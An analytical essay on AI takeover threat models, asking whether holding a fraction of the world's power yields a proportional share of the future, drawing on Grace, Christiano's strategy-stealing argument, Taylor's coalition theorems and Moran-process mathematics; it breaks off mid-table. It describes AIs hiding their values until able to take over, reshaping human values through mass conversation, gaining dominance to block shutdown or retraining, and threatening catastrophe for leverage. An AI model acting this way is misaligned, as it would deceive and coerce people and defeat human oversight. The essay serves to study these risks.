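# Partial and total control of the world: does a share of power now bring the same share of the future?

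## The question and the quantities it compares

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a "takeover" is an event in which an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains control of the world against the will of those who lose power. Most of the discussion is about how capable a system would have to be to take over, and whether a system with unwelcome goals would hide them until it could win. Much less of it is about partial control. Predicting the behaviour of an actor that holds one, ten or sixty per cent of the world's resources depends heavily on how much of the long-run future that share would bring, compared with holding everything.

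In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, a short blog post that she called "just a thought", Katja Grace (2024) imagined a new entity that wakes up in the present world with some unusual values. It may be cleverer, more eloquent and more persistent than most people, but it is too weak to take over. It could feign ordinary human values and bet on becoming all-powerful later, a form of what AI safety researchers call scheming, or it could promote its values now with whatever means it has. In Grace's example, an entity that wants red vertical stripes to appear near the letter X could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause likely to spread, launch an emoji, or coin a slang word. An AI that talks to billions of people every day could do more, by taking its values for granted in conversation or by implying that elites hold them.

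Grace bases the case for the second course on how much human tastes change. The same person, born in different eras, might have wanted glory or humility, a house full of relatives or a quiet flat. She guesses that open promotion is the better bet for any actor in the wide range between an ordinary person and a potential world ruler. To illustrate, a system with one chance in 10,000 of taking everything would get, on average, 0.01% of the future by waiting. If it could instead lastingly shift 0.1% of the future towards its values by talking, it would do ten times as well.

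The post claims that an actor can change values, and through them the future, without any takeover. It also claims that taking over entirely does not obviously gain more for the effort than taking over a bit, since one per cent of the world, in Grace's words, "might get you something like 1% of the future in expectation". The first claim could be true without the second if persuasion worked well but a majority holder eventually took everything, and the second without the first if persuasion achieved nothing but small conquests kept their proportionate value. Grace partly acknowledges a gap in the claim about persuasion, which she limits to superficial changes, meaning shifts in what people want as a means to something else or because of their circumstances. A fashion that fades after twenty years, for example, has influenced the present without securing any of the future.

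She drew two consequences for AI. Systems that promote odd values openly are far more visible than systems lying in wait, so people might expect less scheming. But they might also expect many powerful attempts to change human values well before any system could take over the world, and at worst humanity could lose most of what it cares about in that way. (Grace grants that the change could be harmless, as when people go on enjoying their conversations while the symbols they use come to gratify some obscure urge of an AI.)

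### Share, worth and cost

An actor's *share* is the fraction of the world's resources and other means of influence that it controls now. Its *future influence* is the fraction of the long-run future's resources that ends up serving its values. Because the future is uncertain, the useful quantity is the *expected share*, which is future influence averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A guaranteed 1% of the future's resources and a 1% chance of getting all of them both give an expected share of 1%.

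Grace's remark about one per cent is about the relation between a present share of power and the expected share of the future. This relation is *proportional* if the two shares are equal. Her remark about value for effort also involves how much a share of the future is worth to whoever holds it, and how much effort it takes to gain a share of the world. Any of these three relations can be proportional while another is not, as a few invented cases show.

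Suppose a share of power now brings the same expected share of the future, so that 1% brings 1% and 50% brings 50%. An actor that only wants a single monument to stand forever on Mars may need less than a thousandth of the future's resources, and has no use for the rest. An actor that wants some practice to disappear from the universe, and sees no value in partial success, gets nothing from 99% of the future if the practice survives in the remaining 1%. Both actors can expect the same future share from a given present share, but they value that share differently, and only the second has a special reason to want everything.

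An actor might value every galaxy equally, so that worth is proportional to the amount held, but live in a world where any majority holder ends up with everything. Controlling 40 per cent of the world today would then bring it nothing, while controlling 60 per cent would bring it the whole future. This jump comes entirely from how present power turns into a share of the future.

Even when both of those relations are proportional, differences in the effort needed to gain power can break the pattern. Suppose each of the first 50 percentage points of the world takes one unit of effort. Beyond that, the other actors unite in resistance and each point takes ten units, until the resistance collapses at 80% and each remaining point takes a tenth of a unit. An actor starting from nothing would need 50 units to reach half, or one per point, and 352 units to take everything, or about three and a half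 per point. That actor would get less for its effort by taking everything than by stopping at half, but an actor already at 80% could take the rest for two units. "Bang for the buck" therefore depends on where the actor starts.

These relations are easy to confuse. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, proposed as a premise for arguments about AI that any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals are not those people want it to have) could use to influence the long-run future has an analogue that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain similar influence. In the comments, Wei Dai observed that people, himself included, sometimes used "strategy-stealing assumption" for this claim and sometimes for a stronger one, which adds a premise about worth, namely that human values and the universe are such that the influence would lead to an acceptable future. A reader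 of Grace's post made a related point, that much depends on how "grabby" the values are, since an AI content with a fair number of red stripes is very different to live alongside from one that wants people to spend all their time making them.

### Jumps, thresholds and curves

Grace wrote that control of the whole does not seem "discontinuously different" from control of a fraction. This claim is much weaker than saying that future influence is proportional to present share. A *discontinuity at total control* is a jump in future influence, or in its value, that comes only with the last fraction of control. A *threshold* is a present share around which a little more brings much more future influence, and the obvious candidate is one half. Even without either feature, larger shares could still have an advantage if future influence rises smoothly but faster than the present share. The table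 gives the expected share of the future under four invented rules.

| Present share | Proportional | Smooth but accelerating (the share squared) | Steep threshold around one half | Jump at total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| 49% | 49% | 24% | 40% | 24.5% |
| 51% | 51% | 26% | 60% | 25.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

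The accelerating rule has no discontinuity, yet under it a holder of 1% can expect only a hundredth of what a proportional rule would give. Someone could therefore agree with Grace that there is no jump and still think her figure of 1% is far too high. The threshold rule gives small holders even less, but the final percentage point makes no difference under it, since an actor with 99% already gets as much as it would with 100%. Only the last column contains the discontinuity that Grace says people often assume, with more than half of the future depending on the final percentage point.

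If one actor holds 99% of the world and can expect only 49.5% of the future, as in that column, then either the holder of the remaining 1% gets the other half, which is far more than its current share, or nobody does, because war or permanent defence against the rival consumes it. Anyone who believes in a jump in future influence has to say which, but someone who believes in a jump in worth doesn't, as the earlier example of the actor that wanted a practice to vanish altogether shows.

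No single curve can relate a share of power to a share of the future in every world, because the result also depends on how the remaining power is divided. When ten actors hold ten per cent each, none has an obvious advantage, but an actor with ten per cent facing a single rival with ninety may survive only as long as the rival allows it.

### Dominance and total control

"Taking over the world" can mean reaching either of two positions, and a step toward one is not a step toward the other. An actor has *dominance* when rivals still hold something but cannot successfully resist. It has *total control* when no independent rival holds anything. An army that could defeat all other armies combined gives its owner dominance, even if other people own most of the world's farms, firms and houses. An actor with 99% of the world's wealth lacks dominance if the holder of the last 1% has a weapon that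 could destroy the other 99%.

Grace contrasts small changes with "entirely remaking the world", which is close to total control. The AI that waits in hiding needs less than that, because dominance is enough to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it. If an actor's future influence rises steeply as its share of power passes one half, an actor just below that level has a strong reason to seek dominance, but we can't infer from this whether it would then go after the remaining power. If the steep rise comes only as an actor nears total control, an actor that is already dominant has a reason to remove rivals who pose no present danger to it.

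A formal result in Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) bears on the last step. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility (the average worth of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), the worth of a position changes continuously with that range, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power.

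This supports Grace only up to a point, because Tarsney compares abilities while Grace compares shares. An actor with 99% of all resources does not have nearly absolute power in Tarsney's sense if one rival can wreck everything. His result rules out a jump between almost complete and complete ability. There could still be a jump between 99% and 100% of the world's resources, if gaining the last holdout's consent or destroying it would greatly change what the actor can do.

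### What a share measures

Comparing actors by their resources makes sense only if resources are useful for many different ends. The thesis of *instrumental convergence* holds that they are, and that agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Tarsney's examples of all-purpose resources are money, energy and computing power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that such means would help with many goals from the claims that agents will pursue them and will do so to a catastrophic degree. Comparing shares of resources requires only the first claim.

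"Resources" is a rough measure of power because different resources turn into influence in different ways. Wealth comes closest to giving proportional influence. One per cent of the world's money buys about one per cent of what is for sale, as long as the buyer does not move prices, but it cannot buy what is not for sale. Votes give less proportional influence. Under majority rule, a united 51% always defeats 49%, but a party with ten seats in a hundred can decide every question if the other two parties have 45 each and always oppose each other. The value of armed force depends on what the other side has and on how much easier it is to defend than to attack, which is why a small nuclear arsenal can deter a far larger army.

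Persuasion fits the scheme worst. It changes what other people do with their own money, votes and weapons, so an actor can gain future influence while its own holdings stay the same. The definition above reasonably counts persuasive ability as part of an actor's share, but there is no natural unit for adding a large audience to a bank balance. For an AI with no property and a billion daily conversations, the choice of unit could determine whether its share is almost nothing or very large.

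A deeper obstacle to a single scale is Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of an agent's options by power can predict which one the agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about its goals. An agent that considers most outcomes close to ideal mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that considers most outcomes close to worthless wants the power to raise the chances of a few favourites. These two agents may therefore disagree about which of two positions is more powerful.

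Abilities also don't have to add up to a fixed total, as shares do. Tarsney's example is a group ordering pizza, in which everyone likes the same toppings but would defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and refuse to defer, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it, so power is at least partly divided among them. Grace's "shifting conflict between different sets of values" is a world of this second kind, in which a figure such as one per cent has a reasonably clear meaning.

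## Why a small share might keep its size in expectation

When different sets of values compete for a fixed total, most small holders disappear if the contest goes on long enough, so 1% of the world might bring nothing in the end. Grace concedes that such a holder is "at great risk of losing everything sometime in eternity". She replies that if someone is going to end up with everything, the holder of 1% has some chance of being the one, and she is not sure whether that chance is above or below 1%.

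Grace's figure could be right even if a contest eliminates everyone but the winner, because a 1% chance of everything is an expected share of 1%. The figure holds if the small holder's chance of winning equals its present share. Population geneticists worked out when this condition holds, because they had the same question about genes. A new variant eventually either spreads through the whole population or dies out, and they wanted to know how often it spreads.

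### A contest that luck alone decides

Their simplest model is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. A population has a fixed number of places, N, each held by a member of one of two types. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* (2018) describes each step as two independent random choices, one of a member to reproduce and one of a member to die. The offspring has its parent's type and takes the empty place. There are no mutations, so a type that loses its last place never comes back, and eventually one type holds all N places, which geneticists call fixation. In a contest for power, each place would stand for an equal slice of the world's resources, and each step for an occasion on which one slice may change hands.

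Suppose a type holds i of the N places, and neither type has a competitive advantage. It gains a place when one of its own members reproduces (probability i/N) and a member of the other type dies (probability (N − i)/N), so the chance of a gain is the product of the two. It loses a place when a member of the other type reproduces and one of its own dies, which has the same probability because the same two fractions are multiplied. For example, a type with 1 place in 100 has a 0.99% chance of gaining a place at each step and a 0.99% chance of losing its only one. Nothing changes in the remaining 98% of steps.

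Let P(i) be the chance that a type with i of the N places ends up with all of them. P(0) is 0 and P(N) is 1. From any position in between, the type is equally likely to gain or lose one place at the next change, so P(i) is halfway between P(i − 1) and P(i + 1). Each additional place therefore raises the chance by the same amount. The N equal increases add up to 1, so each is 1/N, and P(i) = i/N. A type with one place in a hundred has a 1% chance of taking over.

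A second argument gives the same result and shows how little it depends on the details. Gains and losses are equally likely at each step, so the average number of places stays at i however many steps are taken. At the end the type has either N places or none, so the average can be i only if the type wins with probability i/N. The average is also i at every earlier moment, so if a treaty freezes the contest halfway, or the parties stop fighting, the expected share is still the original one. Grace's reply therefore doesn't require anybody to win in the end. The expected share stays the same as long as nobody can expect to gain or lose at any stage, whether power changes hands one slice at a time or in blocks of fifty. A single war in which the holder of one per cent stakes everything for a one in a hundred chance of winning the whole gives the same average as a million small exchanges.

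Most small holders vanish in this model, usually quickly. When a holder starts with one place in a hundred, the contest lasts about 518 steps on average, enough for each place to come up for replacement about five times. The rare runs in which the single place grows into the whole population take 9,900 steps on average. About one such holder in a hundred eventually takes every place, which keeps the expected share at one in a hundred. Someone who watched a hundred of these contests for only a short while might conclude that a small share is worthless, because they would see almost all the small holders disappear.

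### How slight advantages upset the average

Competitors are rarely exactly equal. *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024) describes the usual way to add an advantage to the model, a fitness parameter r that skews the choice of who reproduces. If r is 1.05, a member of the favoured type is 5% more likely to reproduce than a member of the other type. The favoured type then gains places r times as often as it loses them.

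The additional places no longer raise the chance of winning by equal amounts. Each rise is 1/r times the one before it, a relation that *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes* (2015) uses to derive the general result. Adding up the rises, and scaling them so that they total 1, gives

P(i) = (1 − 1/rⁱ) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

for any r other than 1. The table applies this formula to a population of 100 places, as an illustration.

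| Places held out of 100 | Chance of taking over with a 5% disadvantage | With no advantage | With a 5% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 10% | 38.9% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 50% | 92.0% |
| 90 | 59.6% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 99 | 95.0% | 99% | 99.96% |

A 5% advantage multiplies the smallest holder's chance of taking everything by almost five, and a 5% disadvantage divides it by about thirty. Even a type with 90 of the hundred places loses everything in about two cases out of five if it has a 5% disadvantage. The advantage or disadvantage is small at each step, but it builds up over the hundreds or thousands of steps that a contest for a hundred places takes.

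The number of places matters as well as the share. Suppose the same 1% consists of 100 places out of 10,000. Without any advantage, the chance of taking over is still 1%. With a 5% advantage it is now 99.2%, and with a 5% disadvantage it is less than 1 in 10^200. Even a 0.05% advantage raises the chance from 1% to almost 5%. So when influence changes hands in very many small transactions, the chance of taking over stays proportional to the share only if the competitors are almost perfectly equal. A weak competitor does much better when there are only a few large, chancy contests. In a single war for everything, a holder of 1% with a 5% disadvantage still has a 0.95% chance.

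Without luck, the faster competitor always wins in the end. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of two investors who start with $50 each. One triples their money each year and the other doubles it. After ten years the faster one has about 98% of their combined wealth, and that share keeps rising towards 100%.

When nobody knows in advance who will have the advantage, a small share keeps its size in expectation if a hundred separate holders have one place each and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Their expected shares must add up to 100%, so each can expect 1%. But suppose one holder faces ninety-nine places that all belong to a single type, and it is equally likely to have a 5% advantage or a 5% disadvantage against that type. Its chance of taking over is then the average of 4.8% and 0.03%, or about 2.4%. With 100 places out of 10,000, the same reasoning gives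 nearly 50%, because the better type almost always wins and size hardly matters. Grace was right not to commit herself to a chance above or below 1%, because even when nobody knows who is stronger, the chance depends on whether the rest of the world behaves as one competitor or as many.

A type's advantage can also change with its share of the population. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), for example, each type's fitness is its average payoff from games against the rest of the population, so it depends on how common each type is. A type whose members do well mainly with each other, such as speakers of a language or users of a currency, starts at a disadvantage and gains an advantage once it is common enough. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives a "1/3-rule" for these coordination games when the advantages are slight.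 A single newcomer has a better chance than 1/N of taking over the population if the share at which its disadvantage turns into an advantage is below one third, and a worse chance if it is above.

As a rough example, suppose the newcomer's relative fitness improves by one percentage point for every ten places it gains out of a hundred. If it breaks even at a quarter of the population, it starts with a disadvantage of about 2.5% and still has a 1.2% chance of taking over. If it breaks even only at half, its chance is about 0.4%. A small holder can therefore be weak while it is small and still keep more than its present share in expectation, but only if it breaks even early enough. Majority voting suggests a break-even point of one half, which is too late.

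Two of the model's simplifications need checking before anyone applies it to values. One is that every member can replace every other with equal probability. Suppose instead that one member sits at the centre of a star and ninety-nine others are connected only to the centre. All are equally likely to reproduce, and each new offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Whenever an outer member reproduces, its offspring therefore replaces the member at the centre. As a result, a newcomer at the centre has about one chance in 9,800 of taking over the population, while a newcomer on the edge, with the same initial share, has slightly more than one in a hundred.

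The other simplification is to rule out mutation, which *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes as "spontaneous switching from one type to another". People do change their values spontaneously, and Grace's case for persuasion depends on how much they change. If members of each type switch to the other at the same rate, the expected share of each type moves towards one half, whatever it was at the start. A present share then affects the very long run only if values stop changing before its effect has disappeared.

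### Coalitions in a symmetric game

Individuals in the Moran process do not plan, but an actor with one per cent of the world presumably would. Christiano relies on a different argument for proportional shares, from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor's players choose how to act, and groups of them can act together.

In a unit-sum game, each of n players submits an action, and a rule then divides a fixed prize among them into nonnegative portions that add up to one. The division may also depend on a feature of the environment that the players do not know. The game is *symmetric* if swapping players only swaps their portions, so that a player's portion depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions jointly, possibly using a shared source of randomness, such as a coin they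 can all see. Taylor asks how large an expected portion a coalition can guarantee itself in every environment.

Her first theorem is that, for any number of players and any fraction, however small, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get all but that fraction of the prize. The proof constructs such a game. For example, a hundred players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number divide the prize equally, with ties going to the lower number. Fifty-one players secretly agree on a number picked at random, which is then certain to be the most popular. Each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of naming it too, and would then receive less than a fifty-first of the prize, so the forty-nine outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of it. Their expected share can be made as small as we like by giving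 the players more numbers to choose from.

Taylor infers that coalitions without a majority have no good general strategy. Her second theorem is about large majorities. If a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows how the others choose their actions, then it has a policy that brings it at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation. For example, a coalition with two thirds of the players can get at least two thirds of the prize in expectation, and one with 99% can get at least 99%.

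The proof starts with a coalition of 99 players against a single outsider, so k is 100. The outsider may choose its action at random, and each coalition member independently chooses its own action with the same probabilities. Because the game is symmetric, all hundred players then have the same expected portion, which must be a hundredth. If the outsiders are a group of five, the coalition divides into groups of five, and each group copies the way the outsiders choose together. Any players left over can do anything, since whatever they receive only adds to the coalition's total.

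The coalition needs to know how the outsiders choose, but not which action they will pick or anything about the environment. If the outsiders' strategy is good in the actual world, copies of it are equally good. Taylor also notes that the second theorem does not depend on secrecy in the way the first does. She thinks a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a large coalition may not be able to keep its random number secret. When the majority only imitates, its groups need no more coordination than the minority has.

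When a coalition's size falls between the fractions in the theorem, the theorem guarantees it less than its share of the players. A coalition with 60% of the players, for example, is guaranteed only half of the prize, because it falls short of two thirds. A five-player game shows that it may be unable to get more. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more common colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour divide the money. (If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays.) Two allies who pick different colours always make money at the expense of the other three. If the other three all pick blue, there are four blues and one red, and the pair makes three dollars between them. If the three split, the pair makes fifty cents. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game, in which the three players can get no more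 than half of the prize. In larger versions with more colours, even coalitions of almost two thirds can get no more than half.

Strictly, then, even a majority cannot always keep its proportion. The gap shrinks as the majority grows, because the fractions (k − 1)/k get closer together, and at 99% it hardly matters.

### Christiano's ninety-nine groups

Christiano applied this to a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans could then hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources would serve what they want.

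*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same argument with money. A hedge fund manager with a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor and fears that the competitor's money will grow faster. The manager splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds, each of which invests as the competitor does. All ten funds should have roughly the same returns, so the manager should keep about 90% of the total. A competitor's strategy needs to be matched only if it wins more influence. If an AI turns its 10% of the world into paperclips, humanity loses a tenth of the future, but making paperclips does not increase the AI's power over the rest.

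The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, that a similarly sized group of humans could match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. Christiano adds that the humans' influence must be *flexible*, meaning that they can decide later how to use it, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

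In both cases, a side can "steal" a strategy without first seeing its opponent use it. One commenter objected that a gunfighter who waits to see his opponent's strategy of shooting first will die before he can copy it. Another replied that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist, so nobody has to wait to observe it. Christiano imagines that an AI working for humans would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy. The gunfight example still raises a difficulty if only one side is prepared to shoot.

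Christiano's argument that this assumption is roughly true starts from the idea that the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. He thinks present decisions barely affect which outcomes are possible, because that depends mostly on facts about distant stars. Settling space sooner would give access to more resources, but our decisions change the date by decades, whereas astronomical events take millions of millennia. So apart from causing extinction, what people do now mainly changes the relative weight of different preferences. This also makes a unit-sum game a reasonable model, because if nobody can do much to change the total, one side's gain is roughly another's loss. The model doesn't cover a threat to destroy everything.

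He also expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes over time, meaning outcomes that no change would improve for everyone. While such a change remains available, every group has a reason to make it. He admits that this is not obvious, since bargaining can fail. Wei Dai replied that it amounts to assuming coordination is easy in the long run, when coordination across the cosmos might be very hard.

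The case is most persuasive for resources. Much of people's influence today comes from controlling money and other means, and the ways of acquiring them look easy to copy. An AI that works for humans can make the same investments as one that doesn't, with the returns going to a different owner. Christiano thinks the same is true of most ways of gathering resources. He is less sure about influence that depends on particular institutions. In a parliament with obscure rules, a manoeuvre might favour one set of values in a way that no one with other values could imitate. A group could perhaps avoid this problem by keeping the option of setting up a different parliament, but he says it is unclear whether that would be enough.

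He claims only that the assumption is a plausible default, to keep until someone finds enough ways for it to fail. He lists eleven himself, beginning with the possibility that people can build capable AI but cannot make it pursue human goals, and concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on. Readers were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the post, they estimated how likely it is that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act as if it were true. Of the 23 named readers who answered, 18 gave a figure below 50%, and the median answer was 28%. Respondents chose to vote, so the poll measures little beyond the opinion of interested readers.

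Some of the disagreement is about how the world would reach the starting point. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that humans would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they already had 99%, had solved AI alignment, and were not fighting among themselves. He was more worried that people would deploy AI without solving alignment, in which case he would expect unaligned systems to get most of the resources.

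### A ceiling without a floor

Christiano claims that humans with 99% of the world would get at least 99% of the future, which means that the AI with the other 1% would get at most 1%. This sounds like Grace's conclusion with the numbers reversed, but Grace needs a lower limit on the small holder's share of the future, and Taylor's second theorem provides an upper limit.

The outsider's expected share does have a lower limit if the majority only imitates. With 99 imitators and one outsider, every player expects exactly a hundredth, so the outsider keeps its share. But the majority can do more than imitate. In the game of naming numbers, 99 players who agree on a secret number leave the outsider with one chance in a thousand of receiving a hundredth of the prize, an expected share of 0.001%. A large coalition can fall back on imitation when it has nothing better, but Christiano points out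 that in practice it often would have something better. He writes that a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", without copying it.

The minority has no such fallback. An actor with 1% of the world can imitate any other actor with 1%, but it cannot imitate a strategy that takes 99 participants. Christiano makes the same point about working with people who share one's values. Someone with widely held values can copy this strategy from someone with rare values, but not the reverse, because the rare values have too few supporters to work with. Taylor's theorems therefore allow a 1% holder's expected share to be anywhere between almost nothing and 1%, even in a game that treats every player alike.

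Grace's reply, that the eventual winner may be you, can still justify the figure of 1% if nobody knows who will belong to the majority. Suppose that 51 out of 100 equal holders will band together, shut out the rest and divide the future equally. Each member then gets 1/51 of the future. If every holder is equally likely to be a member, each has a 51% chance of belonging, so its expected share is exactly 1%, even though 49 holders will get nothing. A holder that the others are reluctant to accept, with only a 10% chance of belonging, can expect about 0.2% of the future from the same 1% of the world. An AI whose values hardly anyone shares could easily be in that position, unless it can offer something that makes the others want it as an ally.

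## When equal resources buy unequal influence

Christiano's argument about the ninety-nine groups assumes that 1% of the world's resources is equally effective whoever holds it. He lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and most are reasons one holder might get far more out of that 1% than another. A reader of his post traced nine of the eleven to three causes: some goals make influence easier to gather, some actors can destroy part of the prize, and people want many things besides influence over the distant future.

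The reader left out two considerations. One is value drift between generations. The other is that much of our influence may come through simulations of civilisations like ours. Christiano sees no particular reason why that would break the assumption, so it neither helps nor hurts a small holder.

### Goals that are easier to serve

The failure Christiano considers most important is AI that people cannot align with their own goals. If every very capable AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips and useless to everyone else. This failure helps an actor with few resources whose goals are ones that AI systems readily acquire, but it hurts a small group of humans as much as a large one.

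A milder version of the problem could remain even if AI systems did try to help. Wei Dai worried about an AI that respects its user's decisions, including the mistaken ones, while a rival AI plans for itself. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent. The user can see the opponent getting better positions, but can only respond by handing every move to an AI that plays to win. Christiano replied that a helpful AI could get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later what to do with it. That works for users who will accept moves they don't understand. Users who insist on following the reasoning lose influence that a small holder with no user to consult would keep.

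Organisations can have the same problem. If it is easier to build effective companies and governments around goals that are simple to measure, those goals gain influence at the expense of others. Christiano worries less about this, because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. Here too, whether a small holder gains or loses influence depends on how easy its goal is to measure.

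Christiano thinks value drift is the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them, because decisions passed to people who wanted other things. Christiano is fairly relaxed about drift among humans. His own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he thinks machines may make most decisions within sixty years, which would make the handover to each new generation optional. Drift hurts any holder of power that depends on successors, whatever its share. A small holder gains if it can store its goals in a machine that keeps them unchanged while everyone else's values drift.

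Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" might win converts more easily than subtle values do. A persuasive ideology helps small groups most, because a group with 1% of the world has the other 99% left to convert. A small group with an unappealing ideology can quickly lose its few supporters.

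Simple goals may help with coordination too. AI systems with explicit values could agree on a precise compromise and then act as one. Humans, who want to keep their influence flexible, would have to rely on some form of joint government. AI systems with 1% of the resources could then be very efficient, while humans fail to form ninety-nine equally efficient coalitions. Christiano notes that the size of the efficiency gain limits the damage. For example, if acting as one made the AI systems' resources twice as effective, their share of influence would rise from 1% to just under 2%. Differences in coordination help a united small holder that faces a divided majority, but hurt a small holder that is itself divided.

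### Owners who can be killed or talked round

An AI that works for people has to keep them alive, both because they want to live and because they may need time to work out what else they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems humans depend on. Christiano adds that the asymmetry might run the other way, since values that exist only in machines depend on complicated infrastructure. An AI that runs in three data centres, for example, may be easier to eliminate than eight billion people. Not needing living humans therefore gives the holder of a small share of power an advantage only if what it depends on is harder to destroy than humans are.

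A rival can gain control of resources by changing their owner's mind, without killing anyone. If an AI's goal is to do "whatever Paul wants", a rival can redirect all of the AI's resources by manipulating Paul. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would refuse to live like that. Christiano thinks the danger of manipulation could be worse than the physical danger, because people would accept isolation from germs more readily than isolation from each other. A small holder with fixed goals benefits from this vulnerability to manipulation, but a small group of people is as easy to manipulate as a large one and has fewer members to notice it.

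### Spending on the present

People care about many things besides the far future. Christiano imagines that an AI with 1% of the world's resources puts everything into long-run influence, while the humans, with 99%, put in one tenth. He says it would not be too surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. The exact share is about 9.2%, since the AI contributes 1 unit and the humans contribute 9.9.

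The same arithmetic gives very different results for small and large holders. The table illustrates this with the AI's share of all resources devoted to the future.

| AI's share now | If humans devote a tenth to the future | If humans devote a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

In the middle column, patience multiplies a tiny share almost tenfold, but it can't double a share of one half. A small group can also lose share by being less patient than everyone else. If it starts with 1% and devotes a tenth of its resources to the future while everyone else devotes everything, it ends up with about 0.1%.

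Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. That is accurate if humans set aside a tenth of their resources once and then invest it as well as the AI invests its own, because the AI's share then stays at 9.2%. But suppose everyone earns 5% a year, the AI reinvests all of it, and humans spend four fifths of their income every year. Human wealth then grows by 1% a year and the AI's by 5%, so the AI catches up after about 118 years. The AI's future share therefore depends heavily on whether the people who care about the future own a separate fund or have to compete with present needs for resources every year.

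Christiano suggests that a majority could recover some of the advantage, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai thought Christiano was taking even a one-time loss too lightly. If people would conclude on reflection that they should devote much more of their resources to the long run, their present habits would be a mistake, and the AI would gain from that mistake.

### Threats that a majority cannot copy

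In Christiano's bargaining example, 99% of the agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly, and he says the majority has no way to copy this strategy.

If both sides care only about their average share of the future, the majority does better to refuse only if the chance that the minority would carry out its threat is below about 49%. Refusing leaves the majority with 99% if the threat is empty and nothing if it is real, while giving in leaves it with 50%. A smaller demand can succeed with a much less credible threat. If the minority asks for 10% of the future, the majority does better to give in once it thinks the threat is more than about 9% likely to be real.

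The minority risks 1% of the future to gain another 49%. Even if it would certainly carry out its threat, the threat is worth making as long as the chance that the majority gives in is above 2%. The majority could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets the last 1%, but it would be risking 99% to gain 1%, so the chance that the minority gives in would have to be above 99%. Dividing the majority into ninety-nine groups, as in Christiano's original argument, doesn't help, because each group has the same values as the other ninety-eight and would destroy a 99% share of the future that it wants by carrying out a threat.

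If the other 99% instead belong to ninety-nine holders who all want different things, each can make the same threat and none has an advantage. Their expected shares are still equal, but they add up to less than 100% if there is any chance that somebody carries out a threat. The minority in Christiano's example benefits as much from the majority's shared values as from its own small size.

This depends on a weapon that most holders of 1% don't have. A majority that sees the threat coming may also be able to disarm the minority first, and Christiano has no strong view about how serious the problem is. Very advanced physics could make disarming the minority harder. Some people who discuss the far future worry about vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If a small group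 could trigger it, the majority would have to police every place where anyone might try.

An actor that doesn't care whether the world survives can gain an advantage without making any explicit threat, by using productive but dangerous technologies that others avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because it seems far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, though he grants that future technology could change this. An actor with a small share of resources also has less reason to be careful, even if it wants the world to survive. Suppose one actor holds 99% of the future's resources and another holds 1%, and a precaution that uses 0.1% of the total lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The expected gain is 0.99% of the total for the larger holder but only 0.01% for the smaller one. The larger holder will therefore provide everything the precaution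 needs, and the smaller one will benefit without contributing.

### Wei Dai's button

Wei Dai devised a small game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even between two players who care only about outcomes. Either player A wins, player B wins, or both lose. Their payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
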